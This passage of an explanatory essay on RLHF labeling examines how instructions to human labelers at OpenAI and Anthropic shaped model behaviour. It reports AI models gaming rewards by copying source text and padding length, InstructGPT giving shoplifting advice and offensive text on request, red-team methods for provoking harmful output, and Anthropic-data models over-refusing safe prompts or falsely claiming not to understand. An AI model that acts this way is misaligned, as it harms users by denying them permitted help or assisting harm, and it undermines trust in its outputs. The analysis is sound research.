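They scaled the reward so that scores for untrained GPT-2's summaries had a standard deviation of 1, so this is a lead of about 0.6 standard deviations. For Reddit posts, with β = 0.03, a lead of about 0.12 would be enough. Both figures are rough because they are based on the simplification that every sentence is a separate choice. If training fell short of the optimum, the real lead was larger.

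### Where researchers and labelers disagreed

Ziegler and colleagues evaluated the finished models by asking three labelers to pick the best summary for each of 1,024 texts per dataset. The majority preferred the RLHF model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers found this worrying. Copying the first three sentences of the source also beat the human summaries, 97% and 89% of the time, and narrowly beat the RLHF model.

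OpenAI's researchers didn't share this preference. They reported that they found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message, but they published no count of their own preferences because they were uneasy about presenting results based on their own labels. The only such result they published is the accuracy check in the table above.

They did measure agreement. Two researchers each answered a sample of 100 questions that several labelers had already answered. With four summaries to choose from, random choice gives 25% agreement. On Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler only 38%. (The body of the paper gives 46% as the researcher–labeler figure, but the table in its appendix assigns that number to pairs of labelers.)

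On the cheerful-text task, labelers agreed with researchers 44% of the time and with each other 38% of the time, a difference that looks like noise. On summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with researchers, by 8 points, as we would expect if they shared a standard that the researchers didn't hold. But that difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is only suggestive. The questions also came from GPT-2 before it was fine-tuned, when it seldom copied, so the agreement rates are a poor measure of how much the two groups disagreed about copying.

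### A reversed reward

One firm rule in the cheerful-text instructions required labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and not choose it, even if its tone was positive.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and training continued to hold the model near natural language. In effect, the model was maximising

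average −r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

so it gained most from writing whatever the reward model scored lowest. It quickly learned to produce only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only once training had finished. They suggested borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, with which a worker can stop the production line, so that any labeler could halt a run that had gone wrong.

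This was a coding error rather than an instruction gap, since the rule existed and the reward model had evidently learned it. It does show how strongly a clear instruction can shape a reward. Labelers picked only the best of four continuations, so explicit text must have received its very low score because they repeatedly preferred the alternatives. Many labelers would probably have avoided such text without a rule, so the instruction may be only partly responsible. Still, the instructions had no comparable rule against copying.

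### How OpenAI changed its labeling in 2020

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), a team that included several of the 2019 researchers, returned to summarizing Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used larger models and worked with their labelers very differently.

The OpenAI researchers first compared many summaries themselves and talked through their disagreements with a few labelers, then drafted the instructions. New recruits went through paid training in which, for some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers didn't keep recruits who were too slow or disagreed with them too often. The rest could discuss hard cases in a chat room, at office hours and on occasional video calls. According to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, there were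 about 80 contractors, and their hourly wage didn't depend on how many summaries they judged.

The new instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Accuracy, which had dominated the 2019 instructions, now came third. The excerpt that Stiennon and colleagues published still has no rule about copying. But labelers now had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, so they had less to gain from matching its sentences to the post's.

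Throughout the labeling, about 10–20% of each labeler's work came from a shared pool of questions, so that the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they disagreed. In most batches, labelers also compared human summaries with those of a fixed model, which helped the researchers detect any gradual drift in labelers' standards.

On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). These labelers chose between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50% and the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, agreement among researchers went from 48% in 2019 to 46% in 2020, while agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 17% to 54%. The two projects used different summaries, and the later one left out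 cases where either person was indifferent, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Over the whole training set, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was lower, at 73%. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) treat that figure with caution in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, because people in groups tend to conform.

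In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, a 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter nostalgebraist also objected that, as far as he could tell, the same labelers had supplied the training data and judged the final models, so it was no surprise that they liked the result. Ziegler and colleagues had called this practice "perilous". In the main evaluation, labelers agreed with researchers as often as with one another, which partly answers the objection.

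The new models copied much less. Stiennon and colleagues measured overlap in pairs of adjacent words instead of whole sentences. In Reddit summaries by their largest RLHF model, 46% of the word pairs also appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the model it started from. For the smaller RLHF model, the overlap rose from 49% to 53%.

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI found that the models converged on the maximum length. Adjusting for length reduced the largest model's win rate against human summaries from 70% to 65%. The instructions asked labelers to reward both conciseness and coverage, so the problem seems to be the lack of firm rules for trading one quality against another more than a missing criterion.

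### Instructions, pace or procedure

The instructions alone can explain why labelers chose a true copied sentence over three false paraphrases. They don't explain as well why labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to a summary written by a person. OpenAI attributed that preference to labelers wanting to work as quickly as possible. This is plausible, and labelers still face time pressure today, but OpenAI inferred it from the labelers' choices. Neither the 2019 paper nor the post reports how long labelers spent on each question or how Scale paid them. Hagendorff and Fabi also say time pressure might lead labelers to overlook errors when they are paid per summary, and add that labelers may simply not have known what to focus on.

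For news, labelers may have preferred copied sentences because they were better summaries, rather than as a shortcut. The carefully trained labelers of 2020 also rated an article's first three sentences above the human summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a 7-point scale. Much of that gap came from length, but the result surprised Stiennon and colleagues, who checked a sample of 143 cases. In 20 of them, labelers had favoured the copied sentences by at least 3 points. Of those 20 human summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article, probably because they were website "highlights" written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers decided that the labelers had judged reasonably, which casts doubt on the 2019 team's higher opinion of the same summaries.

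The Reddit results are better evidence that the 2019 labelers had a bad habit of rewarding copying. Simple copying beat human summaries 97% of the time in 2019 but did poorly with the 2020 labelers. The two results aren't fully comparable, though, because the 2020 team had filtered out very short and very long human summaries, and the short ones were usually poor.

The collection procedure made any habit of rewarding copying hard to catch. In 2019, OpenAI gathered labels while the model was training and typically needed each answer within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers could already have been used to train the reward model. Scale screened freelancers with test questions on which several of its trusted labelers agreed. If the trusted labelers shared the copying habit, this check would have favoured freelancers who had it too. The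 test questions also used summaries from untrained GPT-2, so they became easier to recognise as the trained model's output changed, and a labeler could in principle take more care over them than over the other questions. The 2020 team instead collected labels in large batches between rounds of training.

A change in the starting model, as well as better management, may explain the drop in copying. In 2020, RLHF began from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same kind of starting model in 2019, under the old instructions and with Scale's labelers, and it cut copying from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news. Those labelers still preferred the model that copied heavily, by 80% to 20% on Reddit. So a different starting model could suppress most of the copying without changing what labelers rewarded.

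Neither team reports a run that changed only the instructions, which could have separated these causes. As a more practical safeguard, Hagendorff and Fabi propose giving labelers practice rounds, with feedback after each, before they produce any data that will be used. These rounds would include summaries made only of copied sentences.

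## InstructGPT: helpfulness ranked above harmlessness

For its 2020 summaries, OpenAI gave labelers six qualities in a rough order of weight. In its next large labeling project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), it gave labelers only three: helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models.

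OpenAI's InstructGPT models were versions of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. GPT-3 had learned to continue text and often did only that. When a user asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with more requests for stories. To train the new models, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and OpenAI then applied RLHF. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for developers who use its language models.

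The researchers knew that labelers ranked these priorities differently in training and evaluation. In a longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they explain that they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation "since this is what we really care about". Doing the same in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. This is an unusual case of a missing priority, because labelers had an order to follow in training but it wasn't the one the developers ultimately wanted.

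### The evaluation instructions

Ouyang and colleagues summarise the order of labelers' priorities during training in one sentence. The longer excerpts they print come from the instructions for the final evaluations. OpenAI revised its instructions throughout the project, so the training instructions may have differed from these excerpts in more than the order of priorities.

In the excerpt for ordinary prompts, a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. It uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and asks for clarification if the request is too confusing. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the output should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. A harmless output doesn't hurt people physically, psychologically or socially, or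 damage property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. It doesn't give bad real-world advice or promote illegal activity, and it contains no sexual or violent material unless the user asked for it.

In most cases, labelers had to rate a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. The helpful output could still win if it met three conditions:

- It was much more helpful than the other.
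- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task didn't seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice.

If two outputs were about equally helpful but had different faults, labelers gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people most affected by the task. If they couldn't tell, they marked a tie.

For borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. At the end of the guidance, OpenAI conceded that these trade-offs can be challenging and told labelers to use their "best judgment".

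These instructions are much more specific than the ones OpenAI used in 2019, since they rank the criteria and describe when labelers should override the ranking. But labelers still had to decide for themselves what counted as "much" and "slightly". The customer-assistant question also has labelers judge from the point of view of the person making the request. That is a sensible way to choose between two answers about a phone bill, but a person who wants to cheat a neighbour would presumably prefer the helpful answer.

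### An example: the dirty mugs

Suppose an office worker asks for a funny notice telling colleagues to wash their mugs. One output is a good joke at the expense of the accounts department. The other reads, "Please wash your mug after use. Thank you."

Under the training order, the joke wins easily. The user asked for something funny, and the plain notice isn't.

The evaluation order favours the plain notice by default because it offends nobody, so the joke has to meet all three conditions to be rated higher. The joke is much more helpful, and a kitchen notice isn't a high-stakes matter. The result depends on whether teasing the accountants makes the joke only slightly less harmless. OpenAI told labelers to avoid outputs that denigrate members of certain groups, but it probably didn't have accountants in mind. Most labelers would accept the joke, and the customer-assistant question also favours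 it.

If the joke mocks a named colleague's weight, the person who asked may find it just as funny, so it can still win under the training order. But the harm is no longer slight, so the plain notice wins under the evaluation order. A reward model would learn to score the mockery above the notice if trained on the first judgment, and below it if trained on the second.

Labelers who put helpfulness above harmlessness during training can still use harmlessness to choose between equally helpful responses, for example by picking the kinder of two equally funny notices. We therefore expect the training to reduce harm where the response stays just as helpful, but not where the user has asked for something harmful.

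### Toxicity under three kinds of request

OpenAI had its models complete 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. The models completed each opening under three conditions: with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, with no instruction, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average scores for the largest models (175 billion parameters), where a higher score means more toxic text.

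| Instruction | GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained only to imitate sample answers | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT scored about 16% lower than GPT-3 for toxicity, and Ouyang and colleagues report that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without an instruction, this advantage disappeared. With the offensive instruction, InstructGPT scored 40% higher than GPT-3. The gap was wider among models with 6 billion parameters, where InstructGPT scored 0.512 and GPT-3 scored 0.261. Among the smallest models, with 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were 0.263 and 0.250.

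Labelers also rated the largest models' completions of 1,729 openings. They too found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about the same without an instruction. The researchers report no human ratings for the offensive instruction, so that result depends on the detector alone. They chose openings evenly across the range of toxicity, which makes all the scores higher than they would be for a typical sample.

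OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post announcing the release, reports that on customers' prompts InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3 at avoiding sexual or violent content, denigration of protected classes or encouragement of abuse. Such outputs were equally rare from both models.

Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of the InstructGPT models is that they usually do what the user asks, even when the result could hurt people. They illustrate this with a hand-picked prompt that asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT gave advice on stealing, while GPT-3 replied with a list of other questions, including one about how to get out of paying for a car.

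### Did the training order cause this?

The researchers attribute the shoplifting answer to the priority given to helpfulness in the training data, and the toxicity scores fit that explanation. InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 when the user asked for a respectful completion, which is both helpful and harmless. When the user asked for offensive text, the two criteria conflicted, and the model did what the user wanted. The scores for prompts without an instruction are harder to interpret. Labelers might have used harmlessness as a tie-breaker there, but a natural continuation of a rude sentence is often rude, so their preference for helpful outputs could have favoured rude text.

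The table also suggests that the change happened during RLHF. The model that only imitated sample answers scored lower than GPT-3 even with the offensive instruction, and the large increase appears only in the model trained on the reward. The comparison is imperfect, since RLHF began from a slightly different imitation model, and the one in the table may have scored low partly because its completions were very short or garbled.

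But OpenAI reports no model trained with harmlessness ranked above helpfulness, and there is a simpler explanation for InstructGPT's compliance with harmful prompts. InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at following instructions of any kind. A model rewarded for following instructions in thousands of innocent prompts may well follow them in a harmful one, even if labelers never had to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness.

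Labelers may seldom have had to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness. They marked only about 7% of the prompts they checked in the reward model's training data as having sensitive content, and a sensitive prompt doesn't necessarily ask for anything harmful. In the final evaluation, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, labelers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, as we would expect if they usually chose the same response under either ranking.

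Rare conflicts could still have mattered. OpenAI set β to 0.02. At that value, by the formula from the flattery example, a preference of 52 to 48 would multiply the odds of an answer by about 55. Real training stops well short of the formula's optimum, but it can still amplify small preferences.

Even ranking harmlessness above helpfulness might not have taught InstructGPT to refuse to help a shoplifter. Labelers can rank only the outputs they are shown. If all of those outputs had explained how to steal, labelers would have ranked the least harmful explanation first, and the rankings would not have trained the reward model to favor refusals. OpenAI would probably also have needed a rule that some of the outputs and sample answers must be refusals.

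Outsiders can't check how often labelers preferred a harmful output. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation for six families of language models and found no published preference data for OpenAI's GPT series. Having several contractors label each comparison might have shown whether they disagreed especially about harmful requests, but OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money.

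### Clear instructions and hard judgments

Early in the project, labelers also marked whether each output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. Ouyang and colleagues add that the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers try out the models, rather than from finished products. The same insult might hurt a chatbot user or help a company train a filter that detects insults.

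OpenAI replaced the label with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class, contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. But labelers in the final evaluation still had to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness and judge which of two faulty outputs was more likely to hurt people, which requires much the same speculation. Putting harmlessness first during training would have brought the problem into the training data as well, since labelers can't prioritize harmlessness if they can't tell what is harmful.

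All 19 labelers who answered OpenAI's voluntary, anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. Fewer than half of the contractors replied, and they may have been the more contented ones, but the result is believable. An instruction to put helpfulness first is easy to understand, but labelers can't learn from it that the developer cares more about something else.

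Clear instructions didn't produce uniform judgments either, since the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The instructions also contained mistakes. For the toxicity ratings, OpenAI wrote a precise priority rule: if two completions are both plausible, and one is a bit more plausible but also a bit more toxic, the less toxic one should rank higher. But the rule equates "plausible" with a score of 2, even though the scale printed just above it runs from 1 (not at all plausible) to 7 (excellent). The introduction to the ratings also describes the scale as running from 0 to 2, so OpenAI had apparently changed the scale and left references to the old one in place.

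### Why OpenAI didn't train refusals

OpenAI was already looking for ways to make the model sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness first, particularly by refusing certain requests. Ouyang and colleagues saw two difficulties with this. Some applications are riskier than others, so the developers of each product would probably want to adjust what the model refuses. The model might also generalise too far and refuse innocuous instructions, as happened when OpenAI later trained a model on refusals.

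Until it had a solution, OpenAI relied on safeguards outside the model. It reviewed customers' applications before they went live, offered filters for unsafe outputs and monitored for misuse. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that learning to follow instructions might make the models easier to misuse and called reliable refusal an open research problem. Ten months later, Andresen (2022) wrote in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, an article about a talk by Ouyang, that nothing stopped the model from following harmful instructions and that a remedy would probably take more human feedback.

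Ranking helpfulness above harmlessness during training was a deliberate compromise. OpenAI accepted a model that would help a shoplifter because it didn't yet know how to make the model refuse without also turning away a shopkeeper who wanted to know how thieves operate.

### Hedging and false premises

Another of InstructGPT's faults may come from labelers following an instruction too eagerly. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It then listed several possibilities, ending with the cannonball obliterating the pumpkin.

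Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from telling labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labelers may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned that preference. If so, the instructions lacked a priority here too, because labelers needed to know when to prefer a plain answer to a cautious one.

The researchers have a different explanation for the model's habit of accepting false premises, which is that few training prompts contained one. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock might provide fuel after a challenging activity. The Clinton example in the evaluation instructions covers this kind of question, but with so few relevant prompts, the model had little chance to learn from such a rule. If so, the gap was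 a missing rule about which prompts to collect. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test either explanation, though they believed that deliberately collecting difficult prompts could greatly reduce both faults.

### What later developers wrote down

Others have reused OpenAI's guidelines, though not always the parts about conflicts between criteria. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) draws partly on them but is much shorter. It asks labelers which of two chatbot responses is more helpful, meaning whichever they personally find more useful, and doesn't mention truthfulness or harmlessness. With only one criterion, labelers have no conflicts to settle, but they also have no written reason to mark down a convenient falsehood.

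Chalkidis found that large developers' public documents rarely explain how to rank helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness when they conflict. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors don't mention an order. Google wrote that it had focused particularly on safety in its first Gemini models, but not whether it enforced this through labeling guidelines or later in training. The companies may well have unpublished rules.

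A single fixed order may also be the wrong goal. *We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the order should depend on the setting, with harmlessness first in education, for example, and helpfulness first in creative work. OpenAI's evaluation instructions already did this to a small degree, since their exception for helpful outputs didn't apply in high-stakes domains. But labelers need to know the setting to apply such an order, and InstructGPT's labelers couldn't see where a prompt's output would be used.

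## Anthropic's helpful and harmless data: criteria left undefined

OpenAI defined helpfulness and harmlessness for InstructGPT's labelers and told them which to put first. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who were training a chatbot at Anthropic at about the same time, mostly let labelers interpret the two words "as they see fit". They explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they were testing training techniques, not prescribing what the words mean. Many of their early models were evasive, which they attribute mainly to a rule about which response labelers should pick.

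The comparisons make up HH-RLHF, the dataset discussed with the flattery example for its tilt towards agreeable answers. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit of the data, counts more than 200 models trained on it. Anthropic published the comparisons and described how it collected them, which is still unusual. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

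### The instructions

Labelers chatted with a model. At each of the model's turns, they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Anthropic ran two versions of this task. For the helpfulness data, labelers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they red-teamed the model (attacked it to find its weaknesses) by trying to provoke harmful responses, and picked the more harmful one.

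The helpfulness task did come with guidance, including worked examples. In one, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. A response that quotes $317 is "terrible", because the model has no access to fares. The best response admits this and gives a rough estimate. The guidance also included a warning to labelers about invented facts and websites. Under its rule for conflicts, the model should politely refuse requests for help with something highly inappropriate.

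Labelers didn't always follow this guidance. They often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, which is labeler error, not a gap.

In brief instructions headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", Anthropic asked red-team labelers to get obnoxious, offensive and harmful statements out of the model. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that these instructions included no explicit guidelines on what counts as harm. Anthropic later suggested, among other things, that its regular labelers treat confident factual mistakes as harmful, which could put a wrong date in the same category as help with a bank robbery.

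Anthropic also did little to check whether labelers shared its standards. It spot-checked their writing instead of their labels because it assumed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are better judges of responses. When the researchers later labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the labelers only about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 26%, compared with 46% for OpenAI's summary labelers over their whole training set.

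Bai and colleagues suspect that their sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. The sample mixed both tasks, so the figure can't show whether people disagreed more about help or about harm. However, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a companion paper from Anthropic, found little agreement about harm when reviewers rated how well 1,000 attacks had made the assistant "say something bad".

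### Picking the worse response

In the red-team data, the labeler picked the harmful response, and the conversation continued from it. The other response became the preferred one for training.

Suppose a labeler whose task is to pick the more harmful of two responses asks how to read a partner's private messages. One response recommends a spying app, and the other claims not to understand the question. The labeler picks the first, so the data records the second as the better one. The conversation continues from the first response, so when the labeler asks how to hide the app, the model has to reply after it has already helped with the spying.

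Anthropic chose this rule so that labelers could fully trick and exploit the model, which suited its other research on harmful behaviour. Early versions of the experiment used the opposite rule, under which labelers had to provoke harmful behaviour but pick the least harmful response. This sometimes confused them, and the confusion often led to errors.

But a good response to the question about the partner's messages would explain why spying is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator". They write that, beyond the first turn of a conversation, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like. The helpfulness conversations tended to get better as they went on, while the red-team conversations tended to get worse.

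The rule would have made tact hard to learn even if the model had often produced it. Suppose one response gently explains the problem with spying and the other is a flat refusal. Neither is harmful, so a labeler might well express only the weakest available preference, and Anthropic discarded those comparisons. If the labeler did see a clear difference, they still had to choose the *more harmful* response, and a response that discusses spying is easier to call harmful than a flat refusal. A reward model can learn to favour tact over refusal only from comparisons between the two, as with sycophancy in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues.

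The data was also limited by the models that wrote the responses. About 42,000 of the 44,000 red-team comparisons came from the project's first model, which hadn't been through RLHF. Anthropic later used improved methods and models to collect 74,000 more helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 more red-team comparisons, with no red-team data collected in the final phase. So when a request was harmful, labelers had few chances to compare good responses.

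### Evasive answers

Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues believe they trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A model could probably score very well on red-team prompts just by saying something like "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being useful. During training, the harmlessness score rose to the upper end of its range in the comparison data, while the helpfulness score stayed well within its range. The KL penalty did little to restrain this. Its coefficient was 0.001, so small that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

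Anthropic reduced the model's evasiveness, but didn't eliminate it, by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. To avoid picking flattering examples, the researchers generated 17 responses to each test prompt and published the one their reward model ranked in the middle. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, the model replied that it didn't understand the question. When asked how to poison a girlfriend, it said it was just an automated assistant and couldn't provide that information. LaMDA, a Google chatbot asked the same question, came closer to hostage negotiation by telling the user not to poison her and asking what the problem was.

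Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) said more bluntly that the assistant was evasive because labelers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. It also reported that the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable question. The paper's new method replaced the harmlessness labelers with an AI model that applied written principles.

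People still compared the finished models, but this time Anthropic supplied the missing criterion by telling them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Anthropic says this is why the model trained on both datasets didn't score further ahead of the helpfulness-only model on harmlessness. If so, a one-sentence instruction noticeably changed what labelers rewarded. But Anthropic doesn't report scores for the same models without that instruction.

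A reward model trained on only one of the two datasets also did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained only on the helpfulness data usually gave the more harmful of two responses the higher score. Bai and colleagues expect some real conflict between the goals, but they attribute part of this result to the shortage of good responses to harmful requests.

The conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness data reduced accuracy less in larger reward models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, since a small model that can't distinguish them has to treat both the same way.

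### The case for open criteria

Anthropic had reasons for not writing detailed definitions. Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. A long definition might have replaced those intuitions with whatever the researchers could put into words. The researchers also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give them as much value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

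The results partly support this. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the better response 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people. Labelers also preferred the chatbot's responses to those of professional writers slightly more than half the time, although Bai and colleagues warn that many of the writers' prompts were easy.

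Bai and colleagues also write that researchers alone shouldn't decide how AI models behave, and they object to private companies doing so out of public view. They suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect preference data, with a wider range of people having a say in how.

Because Anthropic left the criteria undefined, a small group of people it had selected decided what they meant. About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic tried international workers but recruited mainly in the United States. Early on, about 20 people did roughly 80% of the work. Of the 28 regular labelers who answered a survey, one was Black and one was Hispanic. Anthropic also kept workers on based on their writing, which may have favoured particular backgrounds. *Constitutional AI* acknowledges that developers can't avoid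 choosing principles for an AI system, even if those principles stay hidden or implicit.

Labelers' judgments can also vary for reasons other than differing values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that ratings of how harmful prompts are can swing by 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording. It concludes that the raters were reacting to surface features of the text. If Anthropic's labelers did the same, some of the diversity in their data was noise, and clearer criteria could have reduced that noise without imposing anyone's morals.

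### What the harmlessness data contained

To see what labelers had treated as an attack, Chehbouni and colleagues first sorted the red-team prompts into ten groups by topic, including theft, drugs, violence, privacy and racist language. Some prompts asked for help with violent crimes. Others, such as a question about what noises dinosaurs made, were barely attacks, and the researchers classed them as irrelevant. The dataset weights all the prompts equally and has no label for severity.

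They then read 400 of the preferred conversations to develop categories and applied them by hand to a random 10% of the harmlessness data, about 4,200 conversations.

| Category | What the assistant did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declined for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Wrote nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it | 44.5% |
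| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or insulted a minority group | 43.7% |

Nearly 80% of the harmless preferred conversations were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly. In one, a user asks for a list of perverse words, and the preferred response is the placeholder text "<one of the words from the list>".

When a harmful response won, the labeler considered the other response worse. In another conversation, a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. In the losing response, the assistant suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. In the winning response, it asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from instead. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice" because the labeler had no harmless option.

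These shares depend on some difficult judgments. The researchers did the labeling themselves and read most conversations only once. When they relabeled 400, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They disagreed, for example, about whether a lukewarm comment on Black Lives Matter was harmful or acceptable. The overall shares stayed similar, though.

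The harmful share may also overstate how bad the winning responses were. Chehbouni and colleagues report results for whole conversations, and under Anthropic's rule, each conversation continued from the more harmful response. In one of their examples of a harmful conversation, the assistant has already offered to help the user break the law before its final response.

Two automated audits have since looked for different faults. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to find pairs in which labelers preferred a safe response to an unsafe one, and kept only 8% of about 49,000 pairs. It marked 6.6% of the preferred responses as unsafe. This figure doesn't contradict the 43.7%, because the sample seems to include helpfulness data, and both responses to a question about cooking, for example, would usually be safe.

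*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched the training data for labels that contradicted those on similar examples and confirmed 3,873 flawed records, about 2.4% of the total. In some, labelers had chosen a harmful instruction over a safe refusal, which is an error even under the brief red-team instructions. A model trained on the data tended to learn the opposite of these labels, presumably because other comparisons outweighed them. Labels favoring evasive responses were far more common in the harmlessness data, so there was no such majority against them.

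### Models trained on the data

To measure the effect on behaviour, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models that had received no extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained one version of each model on the helpfulness data alone, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

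They tested all nine versions on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and took 25 responses to each.

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
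| Pythia | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness data was partly effective. All three models refused far more unsafe prompts and wrote less toxic text. In one test, GPT-2 had 25 attempts to continue each toxic opening. It produced at least one toxic continuation 54% of the time after training on helpfulness alone, compared with 16% after training on the full dataset.

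A side effect was over-refusal, often with the model saying it didn't understand. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia apologised, said it didn't understand the question and asked the user to rephrase it. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry", so their counts don't distinguish principled refusals from claims not to understand.

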